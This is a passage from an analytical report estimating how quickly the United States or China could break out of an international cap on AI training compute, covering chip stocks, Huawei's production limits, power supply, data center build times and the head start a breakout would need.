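|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and a year's delay costs 5.5 percent of that value, or about $550 million. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. By comparison, PJM's record capacity price would add about $12 million a year to the electricity bill for 100 megawatts.

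Carnegie's $550 million is much less than the $2.1 billion from Newkirk and colleagues' method for a site of similar size. Carnegie treats most of the revenue as postponed, and companies usually take delivery of the chips near the end of construction, so little of their money sits idle. Newkirk and colleagues count every hour of waiting as lost. Their assumption fits a breakout better, because a state leaving a cap may have chips in storage and a rival may finish training during the wait.

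Epoch AI is probably right about the ordinary expansion of AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, including on-site power, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. But paying more helps less over a few months. A government could pay ten times the price for a turbine and still have to wait for it to be installed, unless it took one that was already running.

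### What the United States has already connected

All these delays apply to additional power. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75 percent of high-performance AI computing that year. Multiplying these figures gives about 22 gigawatts in the United States.

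That figure is derived and quite uncertain. The 75 percent is a share of computing, and the country's share of power is lower if American chips are more efficient than the world average. A share of 60 percent would mean 18 gigawatts. The current total may be higher, because the figure is a year old and companies have kept building. Since mid-2024, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months.

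With the same allowance for cooling as before, 22 gigawatts would run about 11 million H100s. A training run on one million of them would need just under 2 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the connected total. If a cap let owners continue serving customers, as the MIRI draft does, these chips would already have power when the cap broke down. The United States could then begin a very large run without further approval from a grid operator, and the queue would delay only additional chips.

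A cap that kept chips switched off for years would be riskier for the United States. Data center owners would want to give up contracts for power they couldn't use, and in a region as short of capacity as PJM, utilities would quickly find other buyers. After three or four years, some of the 22 gigawatts might be supplying factories and homes, and the data centers would have to get that power back or rejoin the queue. Owners could avoid this by keeping their connections through the pause, which would cost little compared with the value of the chips.

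## The chips China could switch on

Idle coal plants and half-empty data centers help a breakout only if China has chips to run. In early 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly 1.8 million H100 chips within its borders, about an eighth of the American stock. The figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 million.

### Counting the chips in China

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the AI computing that Chinese companies can get from every source.

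| Source of the chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. The range of 1.1 to 3.0 million comes from adding the low ends and the high ends of the estimates for the chips inside China. It is probably too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction.

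Legal imports are the easiest to count because much of what Nvidia and AMD sold to China appears in their public filings. Almost half of the legally imported computing capacity comes from 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. The H20's fast memory makes it good at running finished models, but it is poor at training new ones. Chips like this help explain why China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing capacity, an Epoch AI finding reported in Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

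Most of the Chinese-made capacity, about 700,000 H100e, comes from two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies made the rest. ChinaTalk's count includes 650,000 910Cs, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, which would add nearly 200,000 H100e.

Smuggling is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e, the median of 200,000 simulations that drew each unknown from a range of plausible values. ChinaTalk raised it from 240,000 after news broke of an alleged scheme by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and another such case could change it again.

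A December commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), values the restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese entities at $10 billion. At $16,000 to $31,000 per H100e, roughly the legal price range, that would buy 320,000 to 625,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is near the middle of that range.

It is sometimes unclear whether chips are being smuggled or rented. Megaspeed, a data center operator based in Singapore, rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that investigators have looked into whether its chips reached China, which the company denies. If they did, they would count as smuggled rather than rented.

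Rented chips would be a poor basis for a breakout because another government could cut off access as soon as it learned of the breakout. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Latency is a smaller problem. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of it, but latency matters little for training.

In a companion article, also in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that training and serving China's AI models took at least 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that China uses 20 percent of its whole fleet, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million H100e, the same as the supply-side total. This agreement is less reassuring because it depends on the assumed utilisation. At 30 percent the fleet would be 1.9 million, and at 15 percent it would be 3.7 million.

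The official total for September 2026, equivalent to about 1.3 or 2.6 million H100e, offers another rough check.

### The American stock

According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI put the total capacity of AI chips sold by leading designers at 20 million H100 equivalents. The American share of about 75 percent would be 15 million. That is more than the 11 million H100s that America's 22 gigawatts of AI data centers could power, but newer chips do more work per watt than the H100.

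These totals go out of date within months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The United States acquired 78 percent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026.

By the end of 2026, China might have about 3 million H100e at home. That total is ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million plus Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 and smuggling at the 2025 rate. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million in 2026. If 78 percent of that goes to the United States, the American stock would reach about 33 million, even without new chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. The United States would then have about 11 times as much as China, up from about 8 times at the start of the year.

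Published ratios are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang writes of "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Counting the rented chips as Chinese would lower the early-2026 ratio to about 5 to 1.

The gap between individual companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries. According to Parrack, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese government pooled the chips of four such companies, it could match one American lab, at least on paper, but China would still be far behind the United States as a whole.

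### What limits Huawei's production

Export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best process, while Nvidia's manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that fewer than half of its dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished AI chip may contain several.) The share that works, called the yield, falls exponentially with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

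**yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area)**

If half of all 665-square-millimeter dies work, about 66 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies should work. Huawei shrank its dies by roughly this much when it replaced the 910C with the Ascend 950. The newer chip is easier to make but slower, at about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

Dies are not the tightest limit on China's supply of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei also obtained nearly three million dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls.

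The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

This shortage shapes what Huawei makes. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

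- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that China can make
- 430,000 910Cs, which use stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Together they total 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei has shelved its global rollout because demand within China is so strong, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

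The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, and doubled both figures for an aggressive scenario. Epoch AI now puts 2025 production at 800,000, matching the aggressive scenario, and its estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two figures. McGuire's main estimates were therefore too low, but the conclusion about the gap still holds, because even the aggressive scenario gave Huawei only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

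Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about one million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much memory would raise the total to about 11 million, but would cost over $40 billion. In an optimistic scenario, which depends on several Chinese memory makers expanding very fast, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei presented a faster chip roadmap in September, but they still don't expect it to catch up this decade.

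American export policy could change China's chip stock faster than Huawei can. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the Nvidia H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. McGuire considered a scenario in which China receives three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 shipments alone would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. When ChinaTalk made its count, the regulatory status of the orders was still unresolved.

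### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips to work as one machine, whereas Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. On paper, a CloudMatrix has about 290 H100e, and Nvidia's system with B200 chips has about 180. Huawei also planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in late 2026.

leonliao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that analysts should compare whole systems because China doesn't need every chip to match Nvidia's. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has provided some of the best evidence for this view. It reported training a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 10^25 operations, ten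 times the limit in the MIRI draft. China can therefore break such a cap with its own chips.

Huawei's chips would train models less efficiently than their H100e count suggests. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of an Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much useful work in training. The Ascend chips lose more time to communication and failures, so an H100e of Huawei chips may do only half to two-thirds as much training work as an H100e of Nvidia's. The gap between the two chips is smaller, about three to one, when they run finished models.

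Larger systems don't remove the communication problem. In Huawei's 8,192-chip design, data traveling between distant chips crosses several shared links, which can become congested. Epoch AI says that clever software could keep most traffic local, but that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works. DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

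China also can't easily use all its chips together, because Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia chips use different software and connections. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several brands. The government could still use the lesser brands to serve customers and run small experiments, which would free the best chips for the main training run.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

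Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They identified the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so this gave them the IT power each building could support. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers.

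Four buildings were left, with room for 286 megawatts of IT power, and three were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips the buildings probably held, allowing four months between sale and deployment. They estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is a large share of Huawei's best chips, about 11 percent of all the 910Cs available by August 2026. But it is only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which has around 1.1 million H100e. That site alone has well over half as much computing capacity as all of China had at home in early 2026.

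Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data center directory, puts the IT power of the operating buildings at 170 megawatts. Dividing that by the site's 81,000 H100e gives 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. This is the best available figure for a real Chinese site, but Epoch AI estimated both the power and the H100e count from the cooling equipment, the reported share of racks in use and the chips' specifications, so an error in any of those could change the ratio.

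As a check, Cunningham's figures imply that 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per H100e if they were all 910Cs.

### From chips to gigawatts

Chinese sites need more power for the same computing partly because their chips are less efficient. The table uses Blablová and Rahman's figures for each chip's maximum power, which exclude the rest of the server.

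| Chip | Maximum power | H100e per chip | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 W | 2.5 | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 W |
| Huawei 910B | 400 W | 0.34 | about 1,200 W |
| Huawei 910C | 700 W | 0.76 | about 920 W |

Huawei's newer chips may not use less power per H100e. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building will add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. But Cunningham estimates that an Ascend 950DT uses about a third as much energy as a 910C for each piece of text it generates. Both could be right, since generating text depends heavily on memory and H100e measures only arithmetic. Training depends more on arithmetic, so it would be safer to plan for 3 kilowatts or more per H100e.

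At Horinger's ratio, one million H100e need 2.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 0.4 percent of the nameplate capacity China added in 2025. Cooling and other losses raise their demand on the grid to about 2.7 gigawatts. The last column compares that demand with China's spare firm capacity at its August 2026 peak, which was 176 gigawatts on the most cautious count.

| Chip stock | IT power | Power from the grid | Share of spare firm capacity |
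|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e | 2.1 GW | 2.7 GW | 1.6% |
| 1.8 million (inside China, early 2026) | 3.8 GW | 4.9 GW | 2.8% |
| 3 million (rough estimate for the end of 2026) | 6.3 GW | 8.2 GW | 4.7% |
| 10 million | 21 GW | 27 GW | 16% |

China could therefore power its whole stock of chips even if all of them had been off the day before. Many would already be running, though, and would need no new electricity. The chips most likely to need power are those on their way from the factory to a data center. If the delay is four months, Huawei would have about 290,000 H100e in transit at its 2026 rate of production, and they would need 0.8 gigawatts from the grid.

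### Can cheap power make up for weak chips?

*The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Huang argues that China can use its plentiful power to offset its weaker chips.

To match 100,000 GB300s in training, China would need 800,000 to one million Ascend chips, by Cunningham's estimate. At Horinger's 1.6 kilowatts per 910C, those would take 1.3 to 1.6 gigawatts of IT power. China's grid could supply that easily, whereas an American developer might wait years for a connection of that size. But at its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need six to eight months to make the chips, even with no other customers, while Nvidia makes 100,000 chips in about six days.

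Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. One H100e at Horinger uses about 24,000 kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. At the Houston price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,300. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Even free electricity would save less than 2 percent of the capital cost each year.

Plentiful power is more valuable to China as a way to keep old chips running. An American company that already uses all the power its grid connection can supply can add computing only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. A Chinese company can add new chips and keep using the old ones. This gets more out of a limited supply of chips, and over several years it could add a fair amount of computing. Plentiful power also lets Huawei design chips that are easier to manufacture without worrying much about how much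 electricity they use.

### The stock at which power would run short

China would probably run short of suitable buildings before it ran short of power plants. The roughly 22 gigawatts of unused rack capacity in Chinese data centers could support about 10 million H100e at Horinger's ratio, but many of those halls can't cool AI servers. If only a quarter of the capacity were suitable, it would hold 2.6 million. That is close to the whole stock expected at the end of 2026, although chips already running wouldn't need the space.

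Generation would become a limit much later. If dispatchers gave a training fleet a quarter of the 176 gigawatts spare at the summer peak, it could run about 16 million H100e, more than five times the estimated stock at the end of 2026. With chips that use 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, the figure falls to about 9 million. A fleet that stopped on the hottest evenings could be far larger. China's coal plants could average roughly 370 gigawatts of extra output, enough to run about 135 million H100e at Horinger's ratio.

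At one million H100e a year, Huawei would need more than a decade to take China's stock from 3 million to 16 million. China could reach 16 million by about 2030 if its memory makers meet the most optimistic forecasts, or sooner if the United States sells it millions of H200s a year. Meanwhile, China's power supply would be growing. The 110 gigawatts of dependable capacity it added in the year to June 2026 could run another 40 million H100e at Horinger's ratio if no other users needed it.

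## How long sites take to go live

The quickest large AI data center on record, in Memphis, went from the start of construction to 100,000 running chips in a little over four months, even though the local grid could at first supply almost none of the power it needed. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest in China, took almost three years to reach a similar electrical load, although its region, Inner Mongolia, has surplus power. Something other than the regional electricity supply must have slowed Horinger.

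### How cooling towers show that a site is running

Companies rarely announce the day a data center starts working, so most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements. A building may be running if it looks finished, with no cranes and with cars parked outside. Cooling equipment gives better evidence because it only runs hard when the servers are on. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye found what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower in one image and colored "ghosts" around the fans in another. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, Epoch AI's dataset notes snow in some of the fan openings. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off.

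The dates are approximate. Epoch AI gets sharp images only occasionally, and clouds can obscure the blurrier ones that arrive about every three days. It also has to guess how long the work inside a building takes, and that alone could easily put a date off by two or three months. Its default is 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, but it allows three months at some Chinese sites and, at one planned campus in Texas, six months after construction ends.

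Power estimates are also uncertain, because the real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to double what Epoch AI's model suggests, depending on how fast the fans run. But in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right.

### Horinger's slow start

Crews began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. By late February 2025, two buildings were structurally complete, though one, Building 4, still lacked several cooling towers. By June 2025, 20 months after clearing began, Building 1 was running with 42 megawatts of IT power. The campus stayed at that level until May 2026, when Building 4 brought it to 87 megawatts. Building 5 brought it to 170 in August. Epoch AI estimates that buildings there take about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

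Building 4 was unusual because it sat almost finished for nearly 15 months before it ran. Missing cooling towers explain some of the delay. Epoch AI could see the towers by March 2026, with a crane still over the building, but a company in a hurry would be unlikely to wait a year for them. The chips wouldn't have been hard to find either, since the building added 22,000 H100e, or about 29,000 Ascend 910Cs, less than 4 percent of the chips Huawei made in 2025.

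A more likely explanation is that Huawei had customers elsewhere who wanted those chips sooner. Weak local demand is possible too, although about 76 percent of racks in the Horinger area are occupied, roughly twice the rate in other western clusters. A late substation could also explain the dates, and no public record rules one out. So Horinger is decent evidence that abundant power isn't enough to bring a site online quickly, but weaker evidence that power played no part in the delay.

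### Faster sites in China

A second campus in Inner Mongolia makes it less likely that power supply explains Horinger's slower pace. VNET, a Chinese data center company, began clearing land at Ulanqab in March 2024, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The first building was running by July 2025, after 15 months, and the campus had 221 megawatts of IT power by December, after 20 months. Horinger took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts. Both sites are in a region with a large power surplus, so the difference in speed must come from the local connection, the builders, the chips or the customers.

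Construction at Ulanqab then slowed as well. Crews cleared land for four more buildings in late 2024, but none was structurally complete by mid-2026. Epoch AI now expects each to take about two years, compared with roughly a year for the first group. VNET may be matching construction to the supply of chips to avoid another half-empty hall, but that is a guess.

Chinese data centers can be built faster than either campus was. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China routinely delivers 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, largely free of power constraints, labor shortages and public protests. Many Chinese companies assemble data centers from factory-made modules, and Tencent was already using its third generation of these in 2014. But "delivers" probably means handing over the building. Installing and testing servers would add three to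 five months, for a total of up to 15 to 17 months, about what VNET's first building took.

Alibaba Cloud says it can now deliver a large AI data center in 100 days, down from nearly a year, according to TechNode. It saves time by making the power and cooling modules in a factory while crews prepare the site. The company's figure comes without a named site or a size in megawatts, and it may leave out factory work done in advance. A state preparing for a breakout could do that work early, stockpiling modules during a pause and starting the 100 days when it left the agreement.

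Reusing an old data center hasn't been especially quick in China. Alibaba began fitting new chillers to existing buildings at Zhangbei in July 2024. Half the site, with 85 megawatts of IT power, appeared to be running in a September 2025 image that Epoch AI checked, and the rest probably started in January 2026. The first half may have started running well before September, so it took at most 14 months. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* identifies the chips as Nvidia H20s. Their supply depended on changing American export rules, so waiting for chips could have delayed this site too.

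The largest Chinese projects show the same mismatch between buildings and chips. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, has finished a 1-gigawatt data center for domestic chips and switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* doesn't give the construction time, but concludes that China can build a gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, filling the site would take about 370,000 H100e, or five months of Huawei's production at its expected 2026 rate of 880,000 H100e a year. DeepSeek plans a site of similar size at Ulanqab, which might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

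### Memphis in four months

xAI chose a former Electrolux factory in Memphis for Colossus 1. Utilities had told the company that connecting its first cluster would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI decided not to wait. Construction started on 24 April 2024, when crews added a road to the site, and the first mobile gas generators arrived in June.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, shows 25,000 H100s running on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, 131 days after work started. The chips needed 139 megawatts of IT power, or about 180 with cooling and other losses. The grid connection could supply only 8 megawatts, so generators would have had to provide about 95 percent of the electricity at full load.

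The existing building saved xAI the year or so it takes to build a new one, and the generators meant it didn't have to wait for grid power. Installing the chips was much quicker. If Epoch AI's dates are right, xAI brought 75,000 online in 22 days.

Works in Progress puts the capacity of the on-site turbines at 422 megawatts. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, though the site's original permit covered 15. By May 2025 the local utility was also supplying 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for another 150. Cleanview believes a second substation has since raised the grid supply to 300. xAI then removed most of the turbines, leaving 12 with about 198 megawatts of capacity. The site's IT power doubled to 278 megawatts by February 2025 and reached 340 that July.

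Finke uses the record build time of about four months to recommend how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement. Finke reasons that if an outsider starts building a data center that could match the leaders, the signatories need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. But Colossus 1, which set the record, opened with less than a fifth of a gigawatt, and Finke's scenario concerns a site big enough for a frontier training run, such as a gigawatt site. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned build for a gigawatt.

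### A gigawatt takes longer than planned

That 12-month plan matches Epoch AI's forecast for xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2. Crews began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site would pass 1 gigawatt of total power in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, IT power was 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in mid-June. Allowing for cooling, the site passed 1 gigawatt between April and June, later than forecast and 13 to 16 months after clearing began. IT power reached 1,246 megawatts by late November, in Epoch AI's latest count.

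xAI again made its own electricity, this time at a former power plant site across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. In mid-May 2026 Colossus 2 still had no utility power. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines, with roughly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, in satellite images. Mississippi's regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, which environmental lawyers dispute. In April they and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over the turbines, and in May the NAACP asked a court to shut them down at once. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

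Other companies would struggle to all copy this at once. One rental company, Solaris, has committed about 1.1 gigawatts of turbines to xAI, two-thirds of its order book. A government could requisition turbines from other users, but that would only redistribute a limited stock.

The first Stargate campus, which Oracle and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas, was bare land when clearing began at the end of May 2024. Building 1 was running 16 months later, in late September 2025, with 103 megawatts of IT power. Construction limited the speed at first, because the site already had a 200-megawatt substation, more than enough for that building, and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025 while contractors were still finishing the halls.

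It's harder to tell what held up the later buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026 but weren't fully operational until about May. The site's second 1-gigawatt substation was nearly complete in January, so the wait might have been for power or for installing and testing the chips. Six buildings were ready by September, and all eight were probably running by November, for a total of 824 megawatts after 29 months. Epoch AI had expected the campus to pass a gigawatt of total power in July, so this forecast was also about four months off.

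A lack of power does sometimes delay the opening of a finished American data center. At a Microsoft site in San Antonio, crews finished the first halls, which had only 19 megawatts of IT power, before the substation was complete. Epoch AI therefore dates the halls' start to July 2024, more than 28 months after workers had cleared most of the land.

The table measures each site from the start of visible work. The last column is a judgement from the dates and images.

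| Site | What was there | Months to first chips | Months to 100 MW of IT power | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Empty factory | 4 | 4 | Power, then cooling and chips |
| Colossus 2 | Existing building | 8 | 8 | On-site power and cooling |
| Abilene | Land and a substation | 16 | 16 | Construction |
| Ulanqab | Land | 15 | 19 | Construction, later perhaps chips |
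| Zhangbei | Older data center | 14 at most | 17 | Unclear |
| Horinger | Land | 20 | 34 | Probably chips or customers |

Starting from bare land, Abilene and Ulanqab grew at almost the same pace, with Abilene reaching 206 megawatts after 19 months and Ulanqab reaching 221 after 20. Abilene's capacity then quadrupled in under a year, while Ulanqab's did not grow. We would expect this pattern if Chinese builders were as fast as American ones but had fewer chips to install.

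These six sites were commercial projects. A government racing to break a treaty could build faster by running three shifts and skipping permits. China would find workers more easily than the United States. Electricians do 30 to 40 percent of the work on an American data center, and SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* estimates that the United States will start to run short of them in 2027, most severely in busy states such as Texas and Ohio.

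### Taking power from other users

A government that can't wait for new power can cut existing demand, which Works in Progress calls the fastest way to make room for large new users. It notes that energy planners have always done this in emergencies. During the shortages of 1973, for example, the American National Christmas Tree had a single light. Voluntary savings like that are hard to keep up for long, though, and a training run can last for months.

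China has plenty of industrial demand to cut. Its aluminum smelters make about 45 million tonnes a year and use roughly 13,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, which averages about 69 gigawatts. Cutting that by 4 percent would free the 2.7 gigawatts that one million H100e need at Horinger's ratio. The cut would have to be orderly, because the metal in a smelter's pots freezes if the power is off for more than a few hours.

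China already has a legal process for making companies use less power. Under national rules on managing electricity demand, local governments draw up yearly plans for "orderly power use" (有序用电), which list the companies that must cut back in a shortage. Grid companies carry out the cuts. When drought roughly halved Sichuan's hydropower in August 2022, the province ordered factories in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop work for six days to protect household supply. The order took effect almost at once, and officials later extended it by five days. Toyota and Foxconn were among the companies that halted production.

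Power rationing causes a government much more political trouble once it reaches homes. In September 2021, households in northeastern China lost power with little or no warning, and the public anger helps explain why Beijing moved so fast to increase coal output. Cuts of a few gigawatts spread across heavy industry would be far less visible. But the factories would still lose orders, and their customers might notice, which would matter if the state were trying to keep a breakout secret.

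The United States has emergency powers too, but they are less suited to the purpose. In wartime or in an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections and direct the generation and delivery of electricity without a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days unless the department renews it. In May 2025 the department used this power to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, days before it was due to close. The plant's capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts, enough to run about 700,000 H100s and their cooling. Taking electricity from homes or factories to train an AI model would be a much bigger step than keeping a plant open, and those who lost power would sue.

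Grid operators can physically cut demand within minutes. In February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas, ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20 gigawatts, ten times what one million H100s would need. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold in unheated homes. A 2025 state law requires new data centers and other very large users to be ready to shut down in such an emergency, so political pressure favors cutting power to data centers to spare households.

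In America, buying the power would be easier than seizing it. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a new 100-megawatt AI data center earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour. Its owner could pay a factory many times the normal price of electricity to shut down for a few months and still make money.

A government can seize or buy power, but it can deliver only as much to a site as the site's grid connection can carry. In the summer of 2024, xAI's connection could take only 8 megawatts, so shutting a factory on the other side of Tennessee would not have helped. Reallocation works best at a site that already has a large substation, and best of all inside a working AI data center, where the owner can stop serving customers and use the same chips, cooling and power for a training run.

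### The stages of activation

The ranges below combine the measured cases with the waits described in earlier sections. Because the stages overlap, the longest stage a state needs determines its activation time.

Some of the figures are judgements. The low end for a Chinese refit assumes that crews could match the speed of the Memphis refit, which no Chinese site is publicly known to have done. The American range for refits allows for owners slower than xAI, the company behind both measured cases. The low end for a new Chinese building assumes that a government could use prefabricated modules to finish a few months faster than Ulanqab. Installation times assume that the chips are already in the country. All the figures are for the first 100 megawatts or so, and a gigawatt on one site would take longer.

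| Stage | China (months) | United States (months) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move running chips from customers to training | under 1 | under 1 | Power and cooling already in place |
| Take power from other users, at a site with a large enough connection | under 1 | under 1 to 3 | Sichuan in 2022; US emergency orders, with time for lawsuits |
| Install temporary generators | no measured case | 3–8 | Colossus 1 and 2 |
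| Build a new grid connection | 0–15 | 12–60 | Substations built ahead in Zhongwei, Ulanqab; Memphis, US connection waits |
| Install chips in a finished hall with power | 1–6 | 1–6 | Memphis; Epoch AI's allowances |
| Refit an existing building, including chips | 4–14 | 4–12 | Zhangbei; Colossus 1 and 2 |
| Put up a new building, including chips | 12–20 | 16–24 | Ulanqab, Horinger; Abilene, Carnegie's estimate |

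## Three worked breakout cases and what they mean for a compute cap

Breakout time is activation time plus training time, so a country that gets its chips running months before its rival can still finish training later. The head start it needs to finish first depends on the size of the training run and on how its chip fleet compares with its rival's.

### The head start China would need

Suppose the United States can run a fleet k times as large as China's, and both countries use their chips equally well. A run that takes D days on the American fleet takes k × D days on the Chinese one. China finishes first if

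**China's activation time + k × D < US activation time + D**

Rearranging this gives

**US activation time − China's activation time > (k − 1) × D**

In other words, China's head start has to be longer than the extra time its training takes.

Epoch AI gives Huawei's Horinger campus a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 is about 14 times as fast. If both reach 30 percent of their peak, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 24 days at Horinger and about 1.7 days at Colossus 2. China would need to start about 22 days earlier to finish at the same time. Training in 16-bit arithmetic halves the peak speed of both sites, which doubles all of these times.

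| Size of run | Arithmetic | Horinger | Site 14 times larger | Head start China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8-bit | 24 days | 1.7 days | 22 days |
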